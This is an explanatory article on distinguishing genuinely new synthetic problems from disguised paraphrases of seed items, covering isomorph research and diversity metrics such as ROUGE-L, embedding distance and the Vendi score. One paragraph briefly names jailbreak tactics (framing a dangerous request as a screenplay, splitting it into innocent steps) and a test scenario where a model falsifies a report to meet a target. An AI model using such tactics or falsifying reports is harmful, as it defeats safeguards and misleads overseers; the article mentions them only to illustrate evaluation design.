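# Telling genuinely novel synthetic examples apart from disguised paraphrases

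## Seeds, paraphrases and mechanisms

Synthetic data are training examples or test questions written by a language model rather than a person. The model usually works from a few existing examples, called *seeds*. Someone who wants ten thousand algebra problems, for instance, gives it a few and asks for more like them. Some of the resulting items (single training examples, test questions, scenarios or prompts) are new. The rest are *disguised paraphrases*, which look different from a seed but ask for the same work. An item's *surface* is its wording, names, numbers and setting. Its *mechanism* is what it demands or triggers, such as a solution method, an algorithm, or the weakness that makes a model misbehave. Either can change a great deal while the other stays the same.

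Four small problems show both cases.

- A: A farm has chickens and rabbits, 35 heads and 94 legs in all. How many rabbits are there?
- B: A car park holds motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles with 94 wheels in all. How many cars are there?
- C: On the same farm, with its 35 heads and 94 legs, how many animals must someone pick blindfold to be sure of five of one kind?
- D: A theatre sells 35 tickets, some at 2 dollars and some at 4, and takes 94 dollars. How many of the dear tickets did it sell?

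In A, if every animal were a chicken, there would be 70 legs. The farm has 24 more, and each rabbit accounts for two of these, so there are 12 rabbits. B and D use the same reasoning with wheels or dollars in place of legs, and the answer to both is also 12. C requires different reasoning. An unlucky picker could take four chickens and four rabbits, but the ninth animal must make five of one kind. The leg count matters only because it guarantees that there are enough animals of each kind. A, B and D therefore share a mechanism, but anyone matching words would group A with C because both are set on a farm.

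### How models write items from seeds

Before language models, programs expanded a seed set by mechanically swapping words for synonyms, translating a sentence into another language and back, or altering a branch of its grammatical tree. According to *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026), the results were often near-duplicates, as one would expect from edits that change only the wording. Language models can change far more. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, separates generation by prompting, where a model can expand a small seed set over repeated rounds, from generation by interaction, where several models or roles produce data by debating, collaborating or playing against each other.

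The simplest way to prompt the model is to show it a few seeds and ask for another like them, which is called few-shot imitation. A continuation that fits the examples will keep whatever they have in common. If the seeds are A and B, which share a mechanism, the next item will probably reuse it with stools and tables.

Rewriting works from a single seed. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used it to make disguised paraphrases for their experiments. For logic-grid puzzles, a model planned substitutions in which colours became shapes and "red" became "square", then rewrote the puzzle to match, and a program shuffled the clues. For murder mysteries that rest on a tree of facts about two suspects, they kept the tree and had a model write a new story around it. The new story can change all the names and rooms while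 keeping the deduction that identifies the murderer.

Asking a model for a more different problem can still produce a paraphrase. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, built a system that turns quiz questions into new versions testing the same physics. Of the 247 questions it wrote from 13 originals, 95% kept the physical content and 69% had a new scenario. The 95% is a success for teachers who want another version of last year's quiz. But when Wu and Ismaili asked for problems with a particular theme, such as engineering or astronomy, the system mostly swapped objects and cover stories instead of redesigning the situation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance*, similarly report that models write correct school mathematics problems that lack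 innovation. When they fine-tuned a model on high-school problems, innovation rose and correctness fell. One likely reason is that a restatement inherits a sound structure from its seed, whereas the model has to work out a sound structure for a new problem.

Personas are a common way to make synthetic examples more varied. The prompt describes an imagined person, and the model writes what that person might ask. *FALCON* (2026), a system that generates pairs of an English question and the matching database query, has the model invent a persona for each table of data. One is a television producer trying to revive a reality show, who wonders how autumn and spring premiere ratings compare. Personas certainly vary the questions, but it is less clear that they vary the queries, since a shopkeeper who compares weekday with weekend sales needs much the same query with other column names. The system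 also sets target counts for the query language's reserved words, which it samples from a human-written benchmark. This seems more likely to vary the queries themselves, because those words largely determine what operations a query performs.

Personas can also converge. Paglieri and Cross (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that existing techniques try to match how common each sort of person is, which tends to make the personas behave alike and leave out outliers. They had a model repeatedly revise the code that generates personas, rewarding coverage of the whole range of traits, and beat existing methods on six measures of diversity. Their method widens the range of people, but different people may still bring the same problem.

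In self-play, a model in one role proposes tasks, the same model or another solves them, and both may train on the outcome. The seeds shape the tasks that come later. According to Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, the proposer extrapolates from the structure of the seed tasks, early rewards reinforce that direction, and the range of tasks can contract.

The same team compared several ways of using seeds. They took the 175 tasks of the Self-Instruct pool, a standard seed set, generated 1,000 queries under each condition, and computed a Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct items a collection holds. The pool scored 20.0. Without seeds, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and the two other models scored lower. Showing a few examples, or evolving one seed at a time, produced scores close to the pool's. Prompting with the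 whole dataset as the seed produced the highest score, 29.1. So seeds need not narrow what a model writes, and in most of these conditions they widened it. However, the scores are computed from embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A farm, a car park and a box office differ somewhat in meaning, so A, B and D can raise the score without adding a second method.

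### What restatement costs

A training set full of paraphrases covers less than its size suggests. If 10,000 problems rest on 500 methods, the set has an average of twenty examples of each method and none of any other. The repetition may still be useful.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million mathematics problems from public datasets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. They attributed over 99.7% of the problems to 20 original sources, and found that most of the datasets were variants of a small shared pool. Sharing a source does not show that problems share a mechanism, since one competition archive can hold many different mechanisms. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, counted only repeated text, pooling sixteen such datasets after removing repeats within each. The pool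 had 1,673,514 items but only 1,197,691 distinct problem texts. More than a quarter of the items were therefore near-verbatim repeats of a problem in another dataset, not counting restatements in other words.

For a test, the cost is in precision. Suppose 100 questions fall into 20 groups of five, and a model that gets one question in a group right gets all five right. The test then holds 20 questions' worth of evidence. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the score is about 10 percentage points, where 100 independent questions would give 4.6. Real groups hang together less tightly, and survey statistics has a formula for the general case. With $n$ questions in groups of $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between answers within a group, the effective number of questions is

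$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 100 questions give only as much information as 33 independent ones. A five-point gap between two models may then be noise, even if it looks meaningful on 100 questions.

Paraphrased items are also a problem in tests of human ability. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review, reports that people who take the same test twice improve by a mean effect size of 0.37 to 0.42, while people who get a different form the second time improve by 0.22 or 0.23. But when the second form differs only in surface features, such as numbers and names, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. The gains also seem to be limited to the narrow skill that the items exercise and not to carry over to broader abilities.

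Paraphrases of test questions also cause contamination when they get into training data. Huang and colleagues found 36,148 leaked problems in the datasets they traced. Some differed from the benchmark's version only in formatting, and others had been partly rewritten. A model trained on a paraphrase is more likely to answer the original question correctly, which makes its score a weaker measure of how it handles problems it has never seen.

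### Surface and mechanism before language models

Psychologists needed this kind of distinction long before anyone generated test items by machine. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied what they called isomorphs, problems with different stories but the same structure. They based these on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Each disk can sit on any peg, so the puzzle has 27 possible arrangements. These arrangements and the legal moves between them make up the puzzle's state space.

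Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, describe two of the isomorphs. In the "Monster Move" problem, three monsters hold globes of different sizes and pass them to one another. A monster with two globes may pass only the larger one, and may not pass it to a monster holding an even larger one. The monsters correspond to pegs and the globes to disks, with the sizes reversed. In "Monster Change", the globes stay where they are and change size, so the three sizes correspond to pegs and the monsters to disks. Every position and every legal move in one puzzle has exactly one counterpart in the other. Simon and Hayes defined isomorphic problems this way, as problems whose successive situations map one to one. A, B and D clearly meet this definition, since rabbits map to cars and to expensive tickets, and legs map to wheels and to dollars. A and C are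 not isomorphic, because no such mapping exists between them.

The definition is too strict for other subjects. Wu and Ismaili point out that people solve the same physics problem in different ways, so there is no single sequence of situations to map. Researchers in physics education have tended to use a looser rule, under which two problems are isomorphic if they require the same core concepts or principles. Applying this rule requires judging what the core concepts are, which some people do better than others.

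The classic evidence comes from Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They asked eight advanced doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices) to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. The experts made an average of 8.4 groups and the novices 8.6. The novices described their groups with phrases like "blocks on inclined planes" and "rotational things", while the experts sorted by the law that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. The experts also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

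In a second study, Chi and colleagues used 20 new problems that crossed surface features with laws of physics. One pair, like A and C, differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted entirely by surface features. He labeled one group "Conservation of Energy", but its two problems only mentioned energy in their stories and require momentum to solve. A graduate student sorted by law but disagreed with the researchers' classification in four places. A physics professor who had already spent considerable time on the problems disagreed in one.

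The contrast is less clear in later work. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, note that attempts to replicate the study often fail, because whether sorting separates experts from novices depends heavily on the problems in the set. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mainly on deep structure when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but that shared surface features still made their judgements worse. The distinction still holds, but anyone who plans to have people or models label the mechanism cannot assume that even an expert will always see it.

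Test designers sort an item's features by whether they should affect its statistical properties, such as how hard it is. Features that should are called *radicals* and features that should not are called *incidentals*, terms Sidney Irvine introduced in 2002. In A, the presence of two kinds with different leg counts is a radical, and the choice of chickens over motorcycles is an incidental. Items with the same radicals but different incidentals are called *isomorphs*, or clones, and designers need many of them to make parallel versions of an exam.

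This differs usefully from Simon and Hayes because it treats the sorting of features as a hypothesis that responses can refute. The hypothesis sometimes fails. The two monster problems have identical state spaces, but people took about twice as long on Monster Change. Still, we cannot use difficulty to decide whether two problems share a mechanism. Designers also want items that are statistically alike but use different radicals, which the review calls psychometrically matched instances. Problems A and C might well be equally hard for some class of twelve-year-olds and still be different problems.

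### Three things that move the line

What counts as the mechanism depends first on the domain. For a mathematics problem it is usually the solution method, and for a programming task the algorithm. In red-teaming, where testers try to make a model do something it should refuse, the natural candidate is the tactic. Asking for a dangerous recipe as a screenplay and asking for it as a bedtime story are the same tactic, while splitting the request into innocent steps to hide its purpose is a different one. In tests for misbehaviour, the mechanism is the cause of the misbehaviour. If a model falsifies a sales report in one scenario and a laboratory log in another because in both it faced a target it could not honestly meet, the two scenarios show a developer the same weakness.

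Whether two problems count as the same also depends on how broad the categories are. If the numbers in A are changed to 40 heads and 100 legs, the answer becomes 10. The result is a different problem if a category covers only one exact set of numbers, but the same problem if it covers all problems with two kinds and two totals, all pairs of linear equations, or all of algebra. In Chi and colleagues' study, an advanced undergraduate sorted problems in a way no one else did, first by physical principle and then, for the force problems, by whether they contained objects such as springs.

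The right grain depends on the purpose. Xin wanted to know which training problems reveal a benchmark's questions, and had two reviewers sort 594 pairs into six classes. *Equivalent* pairs are the same problem, perhaps in other words. *Solution exposure* covers training items that reveal something specific about the benchmark problem's solution without being that problem. *Changed instance* means the same template with different numbers and so a different answer. The remaining classes are *related but distinct*, *unrelated* and *uncertain*. Only equivalence and solution exposure count as contamination, so a changed instance like the farm with 40 heads could stay in the training set. That is sensible if the worry is a leaked answer, but a developer trying to broaden a training set would want to throw that item out.

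Whether two problems share a mechanism also depends on the solver, since one problem may allow several methods. A can be solved with a pair of equations, by supposing that all the animals are chickens, or by trial and error. Another method is to imagine every animal lifting half its feet. That leaves 47 feet on the ground, one for each chicken and two for each rabbit, and subtracting the 35 heads gives 12 rabbits. The same arithmetic works for D if the theatre halves its prices, but few people would think of it there. Someone who knows only the feet method could solve A and be stuck on D, so for that person the two problems do not share a mechanism in any useful sense.

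Experiments support this. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised on a Move problem and then attempted problems about changes of size, which were the same problem by the formal definition. The practice gave them no advantage on the first attempt. A benefit developed gradually and became apparent only on the third.

Spiesberger and colleagues deal with this by defining a duplicate through its effect. A training item is a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if the two share an algorithmic core or logical structure, so that learning to solve the training item suffices to solve the test item. The solutions may use different methods. In one of their examples, the task is to flatten a nested list, which means turning a list of lists into a single list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of things still to unpack, while the training example's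 solution calls itself on each inner list. A computer scientist could fairly describe these as two techniques, but the items still count as duplicates because the task is the same. The drawback of the definition is that "suffices" always means "suffices for some solver", so the label on a pair amounts to a prediction about what a given model will learn.

### Labels for a pair of items

"Suffices" may also hold in only one direction. Learning to solve a hard problem may be enough to solve an easy one but not the reverse, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't capture this. Spiesberger and colleagues compared items from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, with items from the public training data of the model Olmo 3. A judge, which was a language model given instructions for the comparison, assigned each pair one of five labels. In the table, "existing" means the seed or training item and "new"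 means the item under examination.

| Label | Relation | Example | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nearly the same wording | Existing: A. New: A with "hens" for "chickens" | Yes |
| Equivalent | Same task in another form | Existing: A. New: B or D | Yes |
| Subset | The new item is a special case or a part of the existing one | Existing: find a rule for any number of heads and legs. New: A | Yes |
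| Superset | The existing item solves only part of the new one | Existing: A. New: the same farm, where each rabbit eats three carrots a day; how many carrots a week? | No |
| Unrelated | Different tasks | Existing: A. New: C | No |

The names are easy to get backwards. Both describe the new item, so a *subset* requires less than the existing item and a *superset* requires more.

*LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of leaked benchmark items in software engineering, divides the range differently, into four classes: unrelated, related but not duplicates, semantically equivalent, and exact copies. Code with renamed variables still counts as equivalent if the logic is the same. The classes don't record direction. Two people labelled each pair independently, and when the researchers merged the four classes into duplicate and non-duplicate, agreement rose to a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect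 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People seem to agree more easily on whether two pieces of code are duplicates than on what kind of duplicates they are. This is somewhat encouraging, but renamed variables are about the easiest disguise to see through, so the figure is not a reason to expect the same agreement on A and D.

### Whether a new combination is new

Pairs are hardest to label when the new item combines old parts. One example is the question of how many animals someone must pick blindfolded from the same farm, with its 35 heads and 94 legs, to be sure of at least one rabbit. The solver must first find, as in A, that there are 12 rabbits and therefore 23 chickens. The solver then reasons, as in C, that in the worst case the first 23 animals picked are all chickens, so the answer is 24. A seed set that contains A and C already contains both steps.

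One answer is that the combined problem is new. By the labels above it is a superset of A, and under the MBPP instructions a superset is not a duplicate. Test designers would agree, since they define an item's content by its radicals and how those combine, and they require isomorphs to match in the whole combination. The argument for this view is that part of solving a problem is seeing which methods it needs. In the question about picking animals, students have to work out the number of chickens first without being told to, and a student who has drilled both A and C may still not notice this.

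The opposite answer is that combining known methods adds only an arrangement of them. Twenty methods form 190 pairs, so a generator that wrote one problem for each pair could be credited with 190 novel problems without using any new method. Spiesberger and colleagues lean this way for CodeForces, a source of competitive programming problems that are much harder than MBPP's. Their scheme there adds a sixth label, *related*, for a training item that covers a component of the test problem or shares its key insight. A second judge then rechecks the pairs that the first flagged as duplicates, and upholds the verdict if the training item gives significant insight into "a major part of the test problem". By that standard, A could count against the combined problem. The paper thus contains both answers, and each is reasonable for its benchmark, because an MBPP task is small enough that a training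 item either supplies it or does not, while one borrowed insight may account for most of the difficulty of a contest problem.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a model that can do A and C can also do the combination. If it can, the combined problem teaches it little and tests little that A and C did not. If it can't, the problem exercises something that neither seed does, and combining might as well be called a mechanism in its own right. The answer can differ between models, even between a model and its successor. One practice in test design is to record which radicals went into every item and in what combination. With such a record, the farm problem about being sure of a rabbit counts as one new combination and no new methods, and whoever uses the data can decide which count they need.

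## Measuring variety by word overlap and by embeddings

A person can read four problems and see which ones share a method. But a set of 10,000 items contains 49,995,000 pairs, too many for people to read and expensive to check with a language model. Most projects therefore start with a score that a program computes from the text, either by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings. Neither kind of score takes the mechanism as an input, so only tests can show how well it tracks the mechanism. A to D provide a small first test.

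### Counting shared words

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. "35 heads" is a 2-gram, or bigram, that occurs in both A and C. The *n-gram overlap* of two items is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

$$J_n(x,y)=\frac{|G_n(x)\cap G_n(y)|}{|G_n(x)\cup G_n(y)|}$$

where $G_n(x)$ is the collection of n-grams in item $x$. *ROUGE-L*, which comes from research on automatic summaries, allows gaps between the shared words. A program finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both items. If that sequence has $L$ words, the usual form of the score is

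$$\text{ROUGE-L}(x,y)=\frac{2L}{|x|+|y|}$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words in $x$. A and B have ten words in common in the same order ("a", "and", "35", "94", "in", "all", "how", "many", "are", "there"). A has 18 words and B has 19, so the score is 20/37, or 0.54.

| Pair | Same mechanism? | Bigram overlap | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| A and C | No | 0.14 | 0.36 |
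| A and D | Yes | 0.02 | 0.27 |

A typical filter compares each new item with the seeds and rejects it if the score is above a cut-off. Suppose A is the seed. With a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.7, B, C and D all pass, and two disguised paraphrases enter the training set. A cut-off of 0.5 removes B. A cut-off below 0.27 removes D, but it also removes C, the only item with a new method. Bigram overlap does worse, because C overlaps with A more than either paraphrase does. ROUGE-L catches B only because B keeps A's sentence pattern. A model that imitates a few examples will often keep the pattern, but a model told to write a new story around the same numbers probably won't.

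Self-BLEU and distinct-n score a whole set at once. *BLEU*, a measure from machine translation, is roughly the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in some reference texts, averaged over several values of $n$, with a penalty for short texts. *Self-BLEU* is the average BLEU score of the items in the set, each scored with all the others as references. High self-BLEU means repetition, so papers often report one minus the score. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by the total number of n-grams.

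We can try distinct-2 and self-BLEU on two sets of three problems: A, B and D, which all use the same method, and A, B and C, which use two methods between them. Each set contains 60 bigrams. The one-method set has 54 different bigrams, giving a distinct-2 of 0.90, and the two-method set has 51, giving 0.85. Self-BLEU over single words and bigrams is 0.27 for the one-method set and 0.39 for the two-method set. Both measures therefore score the one-method set as more varied. A selection rule that began with A and B and added whichever problem raised distinct-2 more would choose D over C.

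### Distances between embeddings

The usual measure of how close two embeddings lie is their *cosine similarity*. For two items with embeddings $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ it is

$$\cos(\phi(x),\phi(y))=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(y)\|}$$

The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and one minus the cosine serves as a distance. Unlike word counts, embeddings can place "car park" and "parking lot" close together even though they share no words. But the embedding of A represents farms, animals, legs and a request for a number, along with whatever it contains about how to solve the problem. C matches A on nearly all of the subject matter, so a general-purpose model will probably place A nearer to C than to D.

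To screen an item against a set of seeds $S$, a program takes the distance to the closest one:

$$d(x,S)=\min_{s\in S}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(s))\bigr)$$

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a model's output in this way, with the model's whole training corpus in place of the seeds. To score the variety of a set of $n$ items, the simplest choice is the average distance over all pairs:

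$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j))\bigr)$$

Variety within a set and distance from the seeds are different quantities, though people often confuse them. If a model receives A as its seed and writes C a hundred times, with new animals each time, every item uses a method that the seed doesn't, but the set contains only one method. A large distance from the seeds is therefore no evidence that the outputs differ from one another. If a model instead paraphrases each of a hundred seeds once, and each seed uses a different method, the set is as varied as the seeds but contains no new method. A high variety score is therefore no evidence that the generator has gone beyond its seeds. A filter needs to compare each candidate with both the seeds and the items it has already accepted.

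An average can also hide clusters. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, had GPT-4-turbo write sets of four sentences about everyday situations, then replaced two sentences in each set with paraphrases of the other two. The average pairwise distance fell by only a quarter, from 26.8 to 20.0, because four of the six pairs in each set still joined unrelated sentences. The average distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour, which they call the Chamfer distance, fell from 20.1 to 3.1, so it is clearly the better measure for finding paraphrases.

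### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapts its score from ecology, where diversity is often measured by the effective number of species in a population. Ten equally common species count as ten. If one species makes up nearly the whole population, the effective number is close to one, however many rare species there are.

The calculation starts from a table $K$ with a row and a column for each of the $n$ items, in which the entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, and every item has similarity 1 with itself. After dividing the table by $n$, one finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which for any valid similarity function are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

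$$\text{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

with $0\ln 0$ counted as 0. It runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. The eigenvalues play the part of the species' shares. In the simplest case, where items are identical within groups and unrelated between groups, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares of the set. This makes small examples easy to do by hand.

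Take A to D and let similarity mean having the same setting. A and C are identical, since both are set on the farm, and B and D are unrelated to them and to each other. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so

$$\text{VS}=\exp\bigl(\tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac14\ln 4+\tfrac14\ln 4\bigr)\approx 2.83$$

Now let similarity mean having the same mechanism. A, B and D are identical and C stands alone. The shares are ¾ and ¼, and

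$$\text{VS}=\exp\bigl(\tfrac34\ln\tfrac43+\tfrac14\ln 4\bigr)\approx 1.75$$

Both answers are correct. The four problems amount to nearly three settings and fewer than two methods. Whether the formula counts settings or methods depends entirely on the similarities in the table, not on which one the user wanted to count.

A real embedding mixes the two. We can imitate this crudely by giving each pair the average of its two similarities, so that A and C score 0.5 because they share a setting, and A and B score 0.5 because they share a mechanism. The Vendi score is then 3.11, higher than under either rule alone. Friedman and Dieng describe this behaviour as a strength, because items that differ in several independent ways are more varied overall. It is a problem for someone who wants to count methods, because the score adds variation in setting to variation in mechanism, and we can't tell from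 the total how much came from each.

Pasarkar and Dieng extend the score with a parameter $q$, the order, which controls how much weight rare items get:

$$\text{VS}_q=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{1-q}\ln\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\lambda_i^{\,q}\Bigr)$$

The original score is the limit as the order $q$ approaches 1. At order 0, the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and at infinite order it is one divided by the largest eigenvalue.

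| Similarity used for A to D | Average pairwise distance | Vendi, order 0 | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting | 0.83 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Same mechanism | 0.50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Half of each | 0.67 | 4 | 3.11 | 1.92 |

The order matters most for lopsided sets. Suppose 99 of 100 items share one mechanism, the last has another, and no other differences count. The ordinary Vendi score is 1.06, so the one new item barely affects it. At order 0.1 the score is 1.72. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity in generated images, and infinite order for detecting duplicates, since a big cluster of copies produces one large eigenvalue. But with text embeddings, a low order also gives more weight to small differences in wording. Order 0 becomes useless because slightly different texts nearly always have slightly different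 vectors, and each then counts as a whole new item.

Friedman and Dieng show that the Vendi score can detect duplication that average pairwise distance misses. They scored molecules from several generative models, using a standard measure of chemical similarity. One of the simpler models ranked among the most diverse by average pairwise distance but was the least diverse by the Vendi score. It had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, which hardly lowered the average distance because most pairs came from different clusters. A generator that writes many versions of each of several problems would produce the same pattern.

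The size of a Vendi score is hard to interpret on its own. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report it alongside a version of self-BLEU for creative writing and scientific ideas. They ran each method 15 times per prompt, so the score could reach 15, but the reported values lie between about 1.5 and 3.5. The 15 answers may still have contained more than two or three ideas, because answers to the same prompt share a topic, which keeps their cosine similarities well above zero and lowers the score. For 15 texts, the Vendi score is 2.65 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8 and 6.84 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5. An embedding model that spreads texts more widely will therefore give the same texts a higher score. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same embedding model and the same number of items.

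### How the measures compare with human judgements

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separated *content* diversity (what a text says) from *form* diversity (how it says it). They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times. Both sets looked varied, but only the first varied in content, so a good measure of content diversity should score it higher.

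Distinct-n did poorly at measuring content diversity. Its rank correlation with content diversity (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) was 0.57 for story endings, 0.34 for replies in a conversation and 0.33 for completions of three-word prompts. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings did better, at 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68. Ratings by other people did best, at 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78. Tevet and Berant also varied a language model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than human ratings did. They concluded that temperature mostly changes form, which is a reason to doubt that raising it will give a generator new problems.

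Zhang and colleagues also found that embedding measures did better overall. They compared 12 measures on pairs of sentence sets and counted how often each measure matched GPT-4o's judgement of which set was more diverse. Guessing would match half the time. On sets written by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU over three-word runs matched 48% of the time, distinct-4 64%, average cosine 77%, and both Chamfer distance and the best Vendi variant 81%. But half of the design used deliberately bad text, such as sentences with their words shuffled. On those sets self-BLEU matched only 28% of the time, because shuffled words form many new n-grams. On the well-written sets it matched 74% of the time, slightly more often than average cosine at 72%, while Chamfer and the Vendi variant stayed at 80%. So a project that has already removed bad items has less to gain from switching to embeddings than the overall figures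 suggest.

The reference labels also came from a model, GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues checked it against five people on 70 pairs of sets, and it agreed with them 80.6% of the time on average, though the people agreed only moderately with one another. Even the embedding measures scored nonsensical sentences higher than sensible ones, with a Chamfer distance of 35.2 for the nonsense and 20.1 for the sensible sentences. Friedman and Dieng warn of the same problem, because random noise is extremely varied. Any variety score needs a quality check beside it, or a generator can raise the score by writing nonsensical problems.

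Neither study tested mechanism, because two sentences about a dog in a park can differ in content but have no method to compare. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) come much closer to testing it in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They took 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and asked annotators whether the two solutions used the same approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates in place of classical geometry. Two annotators labelled each pair and agreed on 80% of them, with 91% agreement in algebra and 67% in both geometry and counting and probability.

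Bigram distance and cosine distance both disagreed with these labels, rating some pairs with the same approach as far apart and some pairs with different approaches as close. Lee and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. The first is scaffolding, their term for the restated conditions, routine set-up and answer format that most solutions to a problem share. When solutions shared more scaffolding, both measures became much worse at telling approaches apart. The second is paraphrase. They had a model rewrite solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning $y=mx+b$ into $mx-y+b=0$. These local changes pushed pairs with the same approach further apart than pairs with different approaches.

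They then tested more measures on larger samples, using GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach. GPT-5.2 had matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. The measures usually ranked a set of solutions with two approaches as more varied than a set with one, but they did much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. In direct comparisons of pairs, cosine distance was the weakest measure for solutions from all three models tested, and plain bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. This reverses the ranking from the commonsense study. A likely reason is that sentences about everyday situations differ in subject, which embeddings represent well, whereas solutions to one mathematics problem share a subject.

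The errors matter more when a model is trained to optimise the measure. Lee and colleagues trained models on mathematics with extra rewards for variety, then counted how many approaches appeared in 16 correct solutions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the count was 1.96 before training and 1.76 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It fell to 1.52 with a reward for low BLEU overlap between solutions, and to 1.51 with a reward for spread-out embeddings. For a smaller model, however, the count was slightly higher with the embedding reward (1.85) than with ordinary training (1.79). The text stayed varied in the runs that rewarded low overlap, but about four-fifths of the late gain in textual variety came from pairs of solutions with the same approach. A problem generator trained with a similar reward could likewise be expected to learn new ways to word the same problems.

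These results concern solutions, but a filter for synthetic problems usually compares questions. Questions have their own scaffolding of stock phrases and a shared setting, and paraphrased questions are more heavily disguised, as when B changes every noun in A.

Evidence from physics is consistent with this. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, transcribed 992 handwritten thermodynamics exam solutions and embedded them with nine mechanisms. They tested whether solutions with similar embeddings had received similar marks, and the best rank correlation was 0.198. This result alone is fairly weak evidence about whether embeddings capture the solution method, since two students can earn the same mark with different methods, or use the same method and earn different marks because one made a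 slip.

In their smaller but more telling experiment, they wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, each in a different formulation. For every statement they added three near-copies, each with one physical error, such as using degrees Celsius where the formula needs absolute temperature. The three errors were the same for all five statements. In the embeddings, each correct statement sat next to its own three faulty copies. If embeddings tracked the physics, the correct statements would have grouped together, and so would the Celsius errors. They remark that the embeddings "behave like novices" in this respect, much as the undergraduates in Chi and colleagues' study grouped problems together because both had inclined planes. With 20 invented statements and one embedding model, the experiment can't establish how often this happens, but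 it does show that a single word can change the physics completely while leaving most of the text, and so most of the vector, unchanged.

### Setting a cut-off

A cosine similarity of 0.85 has no fixed meaning, so choosing a sensible cut-off requires having people label pairs from across the range of scores and seeing where the labels change. Tevet and Berant calculated the best accuracy that any single cut-off could achieve on their sets. For sentence embeddings, it was 90% on story endings, 79% on conversational replies and 81% on prompt completions. These figures are optimistic because the cut-off was chosen using the same labels it was scored against. They also vary by task, so a cut-off that works for stories may not work for conversation or algebra.

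The choice also depends on which mistake is worse. A developer who can easily generate another thousand problems may accept a strict filter that loses some new ones. Someone removing test questions from training data will worry more about the paraphrases that slip through. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If C scores closer to A than D does, no cut-off will keep C and reject D.

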